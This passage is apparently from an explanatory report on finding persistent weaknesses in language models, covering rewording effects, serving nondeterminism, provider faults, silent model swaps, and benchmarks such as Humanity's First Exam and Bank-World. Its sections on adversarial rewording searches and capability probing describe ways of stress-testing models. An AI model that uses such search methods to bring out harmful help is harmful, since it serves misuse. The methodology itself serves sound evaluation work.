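For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the earlier figures of 17.2% and 6.6% differ by 10.6 points, so wording accounted for about 62% of the variation within a question and sampling noise for the rest. These proportions depend on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured the originality and fluency of models' ideas and found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling 11%. For fluency, prompts explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%.

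A tester who compares two prompts only once can mistake noise for the effect of a prompt. *Scientific Agents* (2026) compared a profession-specific prompt with a plain one three times on the same 280 questions. The difference was 1.8 points in the first run, zero in the second and 0.4 in the third.

### The worst of many wordings

Testers who try many wordings and report only the worst will exaggerate a model's weakness. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success in every wording, and a tester makes ten attempts at each of 20 wordings. There is a 68% chance that at least one wording will produce two successes or fewer, even though wording has no effect.

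How often a model fails under rewording depends on how many rewordings are tried. Hou and colleagues used a program to search for harmful rewordings of grade-school problems that LLaMA-3-8B had originally solved. The model failed 64% of these problems when the program could try up to 15 rewordings of each, and 88% when it could try up to 50. A longer search is also more likely to produce a faulty paraphrase, which the search will tend to select.

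As with failed questions, the tester should run fresh attempts on the chosen wording and report how many wordings they tried. They should do the same for a prompt that seems to fix a failure, because the best of many prompts also benefits from luck.

### Failing as asked and being unable

People disagree about whether a failure still counts as a weakness if a special prompt can fix it. It does from a user's point of view, because users write questions in their own words and often don't know that an answer is wrong, so they have no reason to try another prompt. A test of this kind of weakness should use ordinary wordings and the settings that users have, and should count the model as failing a question if its estimated average success probability across those wordings is low.

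Others want to know what the model is capable of. To them, a failure that disappears with a better prompt, more thinking time or tools doesn't show an inability. The tester should search for conditions in which the model succeeds and confirm any success with fresh attempts. This is the right approach when the worry is that a model could help someone do harm, since that person can try many prompts. If the search fails, the tester can say that the model failed under the best conditions found, but can't rule out that another prompt would work.

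The two approaches can give opposite verdicts on the same change. Faghih and colleagues switched thinking on in six Qwen3 models and recorded how many questions each model got right in every wording and in at least one:

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics: every wording | 70.5% | 78.3% |
| Grade-school mathematics: at least one | 96.4% | 97.4% |
| MMLU: every wording | 51.6% | 40.6% |
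| MMLU: at least one | 86.3% | 89.5% |

On mathematics, thinking helped by both measures. On MMLU, it reduced the number of questions that models answered dependably but slightly increased the number they could answer at all. The increase may be partly luck, because MMLU is multiple-choice and more varied answers are more likely to include a correct guess.

A tester who changes the thinking budget should check that the change took effect. In *Scientific Agents*, the provider kept returning reasoning tokens when the researchers requested minimal thinking, which spoiled their comparison. The budget also has to be large enough for the model to finish its answer. In most of their experiments, Hou and colleagues limited replies to 1,024 tokens, even for a model that reasons at length before answering. Some rewordings may have made that model fail only because its replies became too long for the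 limit, and those failures could disappear with a higher one.

Tools and detailed prompts can supply part of the skill being tested. In *Magenta*, both K2-Horizon models solved every AIME problem, in both wordings, once they worked with a system that checks mathematical reasoning in the proof language Lean. The failures are gone for someone who will use the whole system but still matter to anyone who uses the models alone, so the tester should report results with and without the tools.

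## Could the fault lie with the server, the software or the day?

A tester can keep the wording, thinking budget and tools the same and still get different results on another day. In Yang and Wang's retest, Opus 5 did far worse than it had about a day earlier. Most testers use models on shared machines that someone else operates. Some of the resulting variation is harmless rounding, but a fault or an unannounced update can make a model fail questions it normally gets right.

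### Why identical requests get different answers

Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision. The common BF16 format keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so most additions involve rounding, and the result depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

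The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is processing together. A graphics chip has many cores that work in parallel. With a large batch of requests, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial results. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so their traffic can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

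*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) concludes that the variation must come from changes in the batch, because the same multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time. The paper therefore rejects the popular explanation that the cores finish in a random order.

The lab then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the model's arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix slowed the software down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with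 the standard software, 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

Rounding matters more for models that reason at length, because one changed token early in the response can change everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across these setups, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. The standard deviation was about 1 point on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The variation on the AIME disappeared with more precise 32-bit numbers.

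Two widely used programs for running open-weight models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a change in server load alone altered standard SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 grade-school problems. The deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard software, while the paper's method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

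These deterministic modes don't always work, either. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the models' raw scores after changing the batch, splitting up the prompt or reusing saved calculations. Three of the four deterministic setups gave identical scores throughout with Llama3.1-8B, but all four produced mismatches under every kind of change with Gemma3-4B. Commercial services also have a reason not to offer such modes to individual customers, because one request that needs determinism can slow its whole batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case where this cut output by 56%.

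A tester looking for weak spots loses little by not having a deterministic server. Such a server would have returned the same one of those 80 replies every time, so a failure could repeat without being a persistent weakness, just as it could with a fixed seed. Rounding also isn't biased toward wrong answers, so averaging over many attempts deals with its effects.

### Faults that hit only some requests

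Serving faults make answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of the model's requests were affected. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. The error therefore affected some users much more than others.

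The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic has promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

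Noise can easily hide a fault of this size. Suppose a model normally gets 95% of a test right, and a fault affects 0.8% of requests, making the model fail each one. Its score would fall to 94.2%. A tester would need more than 5,000 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level.

### Ten attempts or one event?

If a fault affects a share f of requests at random, the chance that n independent requests meet it at least once is

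1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The chance that the fault affects at least one of ten independent requests is 83% when f is 16%, and 8% when f is 0.8%. But one affected request does little harm. Even if every affected attempt failed, a 16% fault would only lower a success probability of 0.95 to 0.80, which is still far from a persistent weakness. The chance that the fault affects all ten attempts is 0.16¹⁰, or about one in 90 million.

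Sticky routing removes this protection. In the extreme case, the server that receives the first request handles the whole session, and ten attempts in one session have a 16% chance of all hitting the fault. The ten failures then count as one event, and a confidence bound that assumes independent attempts will be far too low. If the tester divides the attempts among two independently routed sessions, the chance that the fault affects all of them falls to 2.6%. With three sessions it is 0.4%, and with five it is 0.01%.

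Running more sessions on the same day can't reveal a fault that affects every request. Testing on more days may not help either, since the routing error lasted a month. Testing through a second provider would have helped in that case, because the error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

### When the model stays the same and the product changes

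People often use a model through an application that adds its own instructions and settings. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, three changes made the company's coding tool worse while its API, the interface through which programs call the model directly, was unaffected:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Why tests missed or underrated it |
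|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Tests showed only slightly worse results and much faster replies |
| Old reasoning deleted on every turn after an hour's idleness, instead of once | March 26 to April 10 | It affected only resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments hid it |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | The first set of evaluations showed no loss |

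Anthropic knew that medium effort would reduce quality somewhat but misjudged how much users would mind. For the third change, the company later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

A tester working through Claude Code might have recorded several new weaknesses that a tester calling the models directly would not have noticed. Both results would be correct for the configuration tested. A report on weak spots should therefore specify whether the tester used the API or an application, and which version of the application.

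OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its own coding tool in 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the Codex team (2025) found no single large fault, but they did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, which they removed, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. Results also got worse when the tool repeatedly summarized a long conversation to make room, which is another reason to start a new conversation for each attempt.

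### Does the time of day matter?

Users often suspect that models get worse at busy times. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested this by asking a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 and averaged each group of ten. They attribute about 20% of the variance in those averages to daily and weekly rhythms, and suggest that providers may reduce answer quality to save resources when demand is high.

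The evidence for a rhythm is weaker than it looks. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so sampling noise alone would give the averages a variance of 0.26²/10, or 0.0068. The total variance, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.0069, so a rhythm could explain almost none of it. Tschisgale and Wulff also found six peaks among the 88 frequencies they checked, but with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, they should have expected four or five by chance.

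*Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a smaller test in which GPT-4.1 repeated a research task over five days. Replies came faster at the weekend, but average results were fairly stable. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Tschisgale and Wulff's advice to spread attempts evenly over a full week is still good, because faults can be temporary. The fault that produced stray characters affected Anthropic's Opus models for only four days.

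### Models that change behind the same name

Providers also change models without telling users. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for up to about four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They then compared each set of 24 readings with the next set.

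They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a month-long study of one endpoint has about a 7% chance of overlapping with a change. Providers' rates ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. OpenAI's total monitoring time was 6.9 endpoint-years, so by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 0.43 a year. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but which many providers run with their own software and settings. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and the providers who answered the researchers' questions would not give details.

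Even when a request gives a model's full name, a different model may answer it. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. In one case, the provider Together AI had announced in its change log that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would now go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Anyone who missed the notice would have kept testing the new model for the old one's weaknesses.

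### Testing whether the model is still the same

A tester can check for such changes with a two-sample test, which assesses whether two sets of replies could have come from the same source. Suppose a model answers "A" to a short prompt in all ten attempts one week, but answers "A" four times and "B" six times the next week. If nothing has changed, the labels "first week" and "second week" are arbitrary, so in a permutation test the tester repeatedly shuffles the 20 replies and splits them into two groups of ten. All six "B" replies land in the same group in only 1.1% of shuffles, which is good evidence of a change.

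Longer replies are rarely identical, so the test needs a measure of similarity. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. They then calculate

difference = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

The test compares two samples of replies, and the result should be close to zero if both come from the same model. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, it typically detected altered models 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models as different from the published versions. Each test cost less than $1.

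Chauvin and Lalanne's method is cheaper because it uses prompts for which the top candidates for the first token have nearly tied scores. At temperature 0, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these few produce two or more when repeated. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. Chauvin and Lalanne looked for five such prompts per endpoint, sampled each 50 times as a reference, and then sampled each three times a day.

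For an open-weight model, the tester can compare a provider's replies with those from a copy running on their own machine. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one reply per prompt from the provider and checks where it ranks among many replies from the local copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The paper also covers dishonest providers who substitute another model for only some requests.

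A detected change may not affect the questions the tester cares about. Monitoring token probabilities can reveal a single step of extra training, which may not alter any answers. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between their measure and differences in accuracy on programming problems. A detected change is a reason to retest a weak spot and see whether the weakness has changed.

### How to spread the attempts

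The tester should request a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, because a general name such as "latest" can switch to a new model at any time. Five attempts a day through each of two providers for a week give 70 attempts per question, more than the 59 straight failures needed to put p below 0.05. Each attempt should start a new session. The tester should shuffle the questions so that the effects of a bad hour are spread across many of them. Each provider is a separate configuration, so the tester should pool results from the two only if they agree.

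Control questions, whose success rates the tester already knows, help to reveal faults. Suppose the tester runs 60 control attempts a day, on questions the model normally gets right 95% of the time, and treats eight or more failures as an alarm. A false alarm will occur on about 1% of days. If a fault lowers the success rate to 80% for a day, the alarm will go off 93% of the time. The alarm is unlikely to catch a fault that affects only 0.8% of attempts, but such a rare fault can't create a weak spot when attempts are independent.

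Controls should resemble the suspect questions in length, tools and type of conversation. Short arithmetic questions would not have revealed the Claude Code bug that affected only resumed sessions. A few controls with success rates near 50% are also useful, because they can show that a model has improved.

For every attempt, the tester should save the time, the provider, the model name that the server returned, all the settings, the full prompt, the raw reply and any error code. The results often suggest an explanation:

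| Suspect question | Control questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails every day | Normal every day | Persistent weakness |
| Fails for a day or two | Worse on the same days | Temporary fault |
| Begins to fail on some date | Results shift on that date and stay there | Lasting update |
| Fails at one provider | Worse at that provider | That provider's settings or a fault there |

### A bad day or a new model?

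The old results return when a temporary fault ends, so the tester has to wait before deciding whether a change is lasting. Chauvin and Lalanne's team counted a change as lasting only if their measure stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. The routing error would have met that standard because it lasted a month, so a provider's announcements and incident reports are also worth checking.

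After a temporary fault, the tester can discard and replace the affected attempts, but should identify them using the control questions or the provider's report. A tester who discards days because the model did unusually badly or unusually well on the suspect question is selecting results again.

Attempts made before a lasting update don't measure the updated model. Suppose a model fails a question 30 times in a row, the provider updates it, and it then succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts. The combined success rate of 15% describes neither version. The tester has to restart the count, and any certification based on the old version expires. The new test should include some questions that the old version answered correctly, because an update can create weak spots as well as remove them.

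## How much of current models' failure is persistent?

There is no single figure. In one set of banking tasks, 43% of failed attempts were on tasks the model never completed in eight tries. On elementary questions, the best models of late 2026 get 96% to 98% of attempts right, but their published scores don't show whether the remaining errors recur on the same questions.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

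Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to measure how reliably models do things that most people can do. They started with about 500 prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning tests, and identified 23 skills that the prompts tested, such as simple arithmetic or counting the objects in a picture. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, that each tested one skill.

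A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable by common sense, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues ran each candidate four times on each of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. This filter is lenient, because a candidate would pass it 64% of the time even if every model had a 95% chance of success on each attempt. A seed's inclusion in the benchmark therefore doesn't show that any model fails on it persistently.

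The finished benchmark has 544 prompts covering 20 skills. They form 136 families of four, each with a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. In one family, the model sees a neon sign and has to list the color of the third letter of each word. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and that raters were right 90.8% of the time overall. That average probably overstates human accuracy a little, since the benchmark has no seeds that two raters got wrong.

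Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, with six attempts per prompt and no web search or code. Their strictest score, family pass^4, counts a family only if the model gets all four prompts right in all four attempts, which takes 16 right answers. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this score. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4% and also had the best single-attempt score, 97.8%. On family pass^4, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest model 18.6%.

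Faisal describes a lenient score that counts a family as solved if a model solves it at least once. The top five models all scored 100%, and the weakest scored at least 98.5%, so there were hardly any families it never solved.

### What the family score mixes together

Part of the drop from 98% to 86% occurs because chance failures add up over repeated answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of success on every prompt, it would get 16 independent answers right only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the time. Its actual rate is much higher, at 92.4%, which means its errors are concentrated in a few families.

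The family score can't show what happens inside those families. Here are three invented ones:

| Family | Success probability on each prompt | Average | Chance of 16 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly unreliable throughout | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 44% |
| Unreliable on one variant | 1, 1, 1, 0.81 | 0.95 | 43% |
| Always fails one variant | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0% |

The first two families are almost indistinguishable, although the model tends to slip in general in one and has trouble with a particular variant in the other. A wrong answer key or a marking error on a single prompt would look like the third family.

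The same ambiguity affects the benchmark as a whole. GPT-6.2 Astra fails 2.2% of attempts, the same number as if it always failed 12 prompts and passed the rest. If those 12 prompts belonged to ten families, Astra would get almost exactly its two published scores. It would also get them if it failed 24 prompts in the same ten families half the time each. Astra would have 12 persistent weak spots in the first case and none in the second. The lenient score can't distinguish these two cases either, if one success anywhere in a family is enough for the family to pass.

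Knowing how many of the six answers to each prompt were right would help separate persistent failures from chance ones. But even if all six were wrong, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the model's probability of success on that prompt is below 0.39.

There is better evidence about which skills cause trouble. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. These shares also depend on how many prompts include pictures. Extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones. This may be because a model that misreads a picture at the start keeps reasoning from that misreading, however long it thinks. If so, visual errors are good candidates for persistent weaknesses, but a tester would still have to confirm them prompt by prompt.

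### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A model that keeps failing a question may give the same wrong answer each time or a different one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference because they wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

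error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance, added up over all questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

These estimates usually used at least 30 answers per question. On multiple-choice tests, the worked examples in the prompt also changed from one attempt to the next, so the variance includes some effect of the prompt as well as sampling noise.

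Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is A. We can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and add up the squared differences. A model that always answers B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0, 0). The right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), so bias² is 1 + 1 = 2, and the variance is zero. The table compares it with two less consistent models:

| Thirty answers | Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
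|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 0% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| B, C and D ten times each | 0% | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| A and B fifteen times each | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The first two models never answer correctly, so retrying helps neither, yet one has an error-incoherence of 0% and the other 33%. A high value therefore doesn't mean that failures are due to chance. A tester looking for persistent weaknesses also needs to know the success probability.

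Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version of this split based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The version with squared differences gave similar results.

Their clearest finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. It was also higher for agents that took more steps on SWE-bench, where models try to fix problems in real software projects. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with about the same accuracy.

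A bigger thinking budget doesn't necessarily make a model erratic. Raising the budget on the science test GPQA improved accuracy, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

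In another experiment, o4-mini answered each GPQA question 320 times, and the answers were averaged in groups. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging can therefore reduce scatter, but it can't correct an error the model makes consistently.

### Objections to "The Hot Mess of AI"

The paper drew quick criticism on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that "incoherence" suggests confused behavior, but the measure is only a ratio, so a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent although it hardly ever made a mistake. RobertM also argues that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most experiments. For example, error-incoherence in the Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

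A reply on the paper's behalf accepted that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it, but defended the paper. Sohl-Dickstein says the relationship with model size is complex and points out that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings. But one of those was a survey of people's opinions, and the other used small models trained on an artificial task. The third, Qwen3 on MMLU, is the most relevant to ordinary questions, and its results were mixed. RobertM is right that the evidence on size is weak.

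Sohl-Dickstein calls the link with reasoning length "extremely robust". *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but offers a different explanation, that a long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the answer options than a short one. That would be a property of the questions, not the models. The cause matters for predictions about future AI but matters less to a tester, who can expect a model's answers to vary more on such questions either way.

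*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that error-incoherence combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies, so a developer who knew only that 60% of a model's error came from variance would not know what to fix.

### Noise between two models

To compare two models, A and B, Wang takes the difference between their marks on each question and splits its variation into data noise (between questions) and prediction noise (between attempts). If the models' attempts are independent,

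Var[A − B] = Varₓ[p_A(x) − p_B(x)] + Eₓ[p_A(x)(1 − p_A(x)) + p_B(x)(1 − p_B(x))]

where the first term is data noise and the second is prediction noise.

Wang measured prediction noise and data noise across many benchmarks and pairs of models, and prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. On SWE-bench, it was about a sixth of that from prediction noise in one comparison of two training runs from the same starting point.

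Wang's result doesn't imply that most failures are bad luck. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both always fail the same 20 and have a 90% chance of success on each of the other 80. Their success probabilities are equal on every question, so the data noise in the comparison is zero and all the noise is prediction noise. Yet each model fails 28 questions on average, of which 20 are persistent failures and 8 are bad luck.

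Comparing models question by question cancels out whatever they have in common, including weaknesses. A tester has to look at one model's repeated attempts to learn how much of its failure persists.

### Never, sometimes, always

In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) had four recent models each attempt 50 tasks eight times. The tasks were set at two simulated banks and included reconciling payments and preparing refunds. Half of them consisted of a single assignment. In the other half, a simulated employee supplied information, approved actions and sometimes changed the instructions. An attempt passed only if it met every scored requirement.

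The first three columns of numbers below combine Rupawalla's counts for both kinds of task, and the last two follow from the published results:

| Model | Passed in none of 8 | Passed in 1 to 7 | Passed in all 8 | Share of failures from never-passed tasks | Chance that a retry fails too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16 | 21 | 13 | 62% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 27 | 8 | 53% | 79% |
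| Gemini 4 Argon | 12 | 37 | 1 | 38% | 76% |
| Grok 4.7 | 8 | 41 | 1 | 25% | 71% |

The four models failed 942 of 1,600 attempts in total, and 408 of those failures (43%) were on tasks that the model never passed in eight attempts. This figure is only a rough guide to persistence. A model with a 20% chance of success on a task would fail all eight attempts 17% of the time, so some of the never-passed tasks may be merely difficult. The figure also leaves out tasks that a model passed only once, some of which may be persistent weak spots.

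The last column avoids this problem because it doesn't sort tasks into groups. It gives the chance that a model that has failed a randomly chosen task once will fail it again:

(1 − 2 × pass^1 + pass^2) / (1 − pass^1)

Here pass^1 is the average success rate, and pass^2 is the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed. For GPT-6.1 Sol these values are 0.4875 and 0.402, so the result is 0.427/0.5125, or 83%.

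If all tasks were equally hard for a model, it would fail retries after a failure as often as any other attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol fails 51% of all attempts but 83% of retries, so its failures are heavily concentrated in particular tasks. Grok 4.7 fails 65% of all attempts and 71% of retries, so one failure is only weak evidence that a task is especially hard for it.

The marking seems fairly dependable. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the parts that a program could not check, and when Claude Opus 5.5 judged the same attempts, the two agreed about 98% of the time on whether the whole task had passed. The simulated employee's replies also varied because a language model wrote them, so some of the inconsistency in those tasks may come from the conversation.

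The models with higher success rates had fewer tasks in the middle group. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) describes a similar pattern in root cause analysis, the task of finding out why a computer system failed. The researchers ran a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times on each case. Depending on the method, Luna solved 32% to 36% of cases in some runs but not all, compared with 7% to 8% for Sol. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol than for Luna. Most of Sol's advantage came from reliably solving cases that Luna solved only sometimes.

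Three runs are too few to classify a single case, since a case with an even chance of success will give the same result in all three runs a quarter of the time, and so look like "always" or "never". But the difference between the two models is large. If the pattern holds generally, stronger models will fail less often, and retrying will fix a smaller share of their failures.

This result is compatible with the finding that larger Qwen3 models were, if anything, more incoherent on the hardest questions, because a model can give more varied wrong answers without ever giving the right one.

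### When several models fail the same task

A failure that several models share looks like strong evidence of a real weakness. In Bank-World, SQ-10 was the only task on which no attempt earned credit, and four models attempted it 32 times in total. If those attempts were independent and the models all had the same chance of success, that chance would be below 9% with 95% confidence.

The attempts are probably not independent, though. Wang suggests that language models behave alike because developers train them on similar data with similar methods, and Hägele and colleagues cite research in which models' errors became more alike as the models grew. Four models can therefore make the same mistake for the same reason. Shared failures can also come from errors in the answer key.

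How models fail is often more informative than how many fail. In one failed attempt at SQ-10, the model looked up how much of a loan the customer had already drawn, then left that amount out when calculating how much was available to pay suppliers. Rupawalla checked the marking with reference solutions, which makes it less likely that the task is faulty.

SQ-22, which asked the models to divide $40,000 among three partners, is an even clearer case. Gemini 4 Argon got the division wrong in all eight attempts and Grok 4.7 in seven. All 15 wrong answers gave the same payments, which would result from leaving out a $275 debt owed to the partnership. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol divided the money correctly in all 16 of their attempts, so the most likely explanation is a persistent weakness in the other two models, not a faulty answer key.

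On other tasks, all four models had trouble but some attempts succeeded. In SQ-20, the bank was entitled to deduct fees from refunds. In 27 of 32 attempts, the models deducted the fees and then charged them again. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the task twice and GPT-6.1 Sol once, so the task is possible. In two other tasks, SQ-1 and SQ-15, 29 of 32 attempts reached the right main decision but did not complete the required actions. These results suggest that the models all have difficulty carrying out a correct decision in full, but confirming this would require new tasks of the same kind.

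Failures shared across models may also disappear within a few model generations. Early models scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 40% to 50%, according to Texas A&M (2026).

### Which results may be out of date

*The Hot Mess of AI* appeared in February 2026, but Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, and the models they tested, including Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, are several generations old. Their formula works for any model, but the experiments would have to be repeated on newer models to know whether long reasoning still goes with inconsistent errors. The results on size are even less certain to hold for current models, because the largest Qwen3 model in that comparison had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. Wang's measurements also predate the models in Bank-World. The relative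 sizes of the two kinds of noise could differ in newer models, but measuring them still wouldn't measure persistence, for the same reason as before.

The Bank-World results, from October 2026, are much more recent, but they cover four specific model versions. Humanity's First Exam already includes GPT-6.2 Sol, the successor to one of them. A developer could fix the double charging of fees in a single update.

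Humanity's First Exam tests the newest models, but its questions may quickly become outdated. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google reports significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months and invites people to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. The original seed questions only had to be ones that models from the spring of 2026 got wrong. Google has kept 432 of the 544 prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, so a higher score from a future model should reflect better skills more than memorized answers. The share of errors that involve pictures could also change as models improve.

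## How are single failures extended to a region?

A failed question fits many descriptions, and each description predicts failures on different new questions. To extend one failure to a region, a tester proposes a description, generates new questions that fit it, and changes them step by step until the model starts answering correctly. Several programs now automate much of this work. They are good at finding candidate regions, but the failure rates they report depend heavily on the search method.

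### From one question to a description

Suppose a model persistently fails "What is 4,738 × 9,126?" The cause might be multiplication, four-digit numbers, long answers or something peculiar to these two numbers. To separate these explanations, the tester asks 20 new questions of each of several kinds, with these invented results:

| New questions | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Add two four-digit numbers | 20 |
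| Multiply two two-digit numbers | 20 |
| Multiply two three-digit numbers | 18 |
| Multiply round four-digit numbers, such as 6,000 × 7,000 | 20 |
| Multiply four-digit numbers without zeros | 2 |

The model can add four-digit numbers, so their length alone isn't the problem. It also gets 6,000 × 7,000 right, which has an eight-digit answer. The best description of the failures so far is "multiply two four-digit numbers without zeros", and the boundary lies somewhere between three and four digits. Most of this comes from questions the model answered correctly.

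### How ProbeLLM searches

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates these steps. The program tests a model on benchmark questions until several failures have been collected, then uses each failure as a starting point for new questions, which a second language model writes. In the broad search, called Macro, the program groups earlier questions by topic, gives the second model a typical question from each group and prompts it to write something different. In the local search, called Micro, the second model stays on the topic of an earlier question and changes details such as names or attributes.

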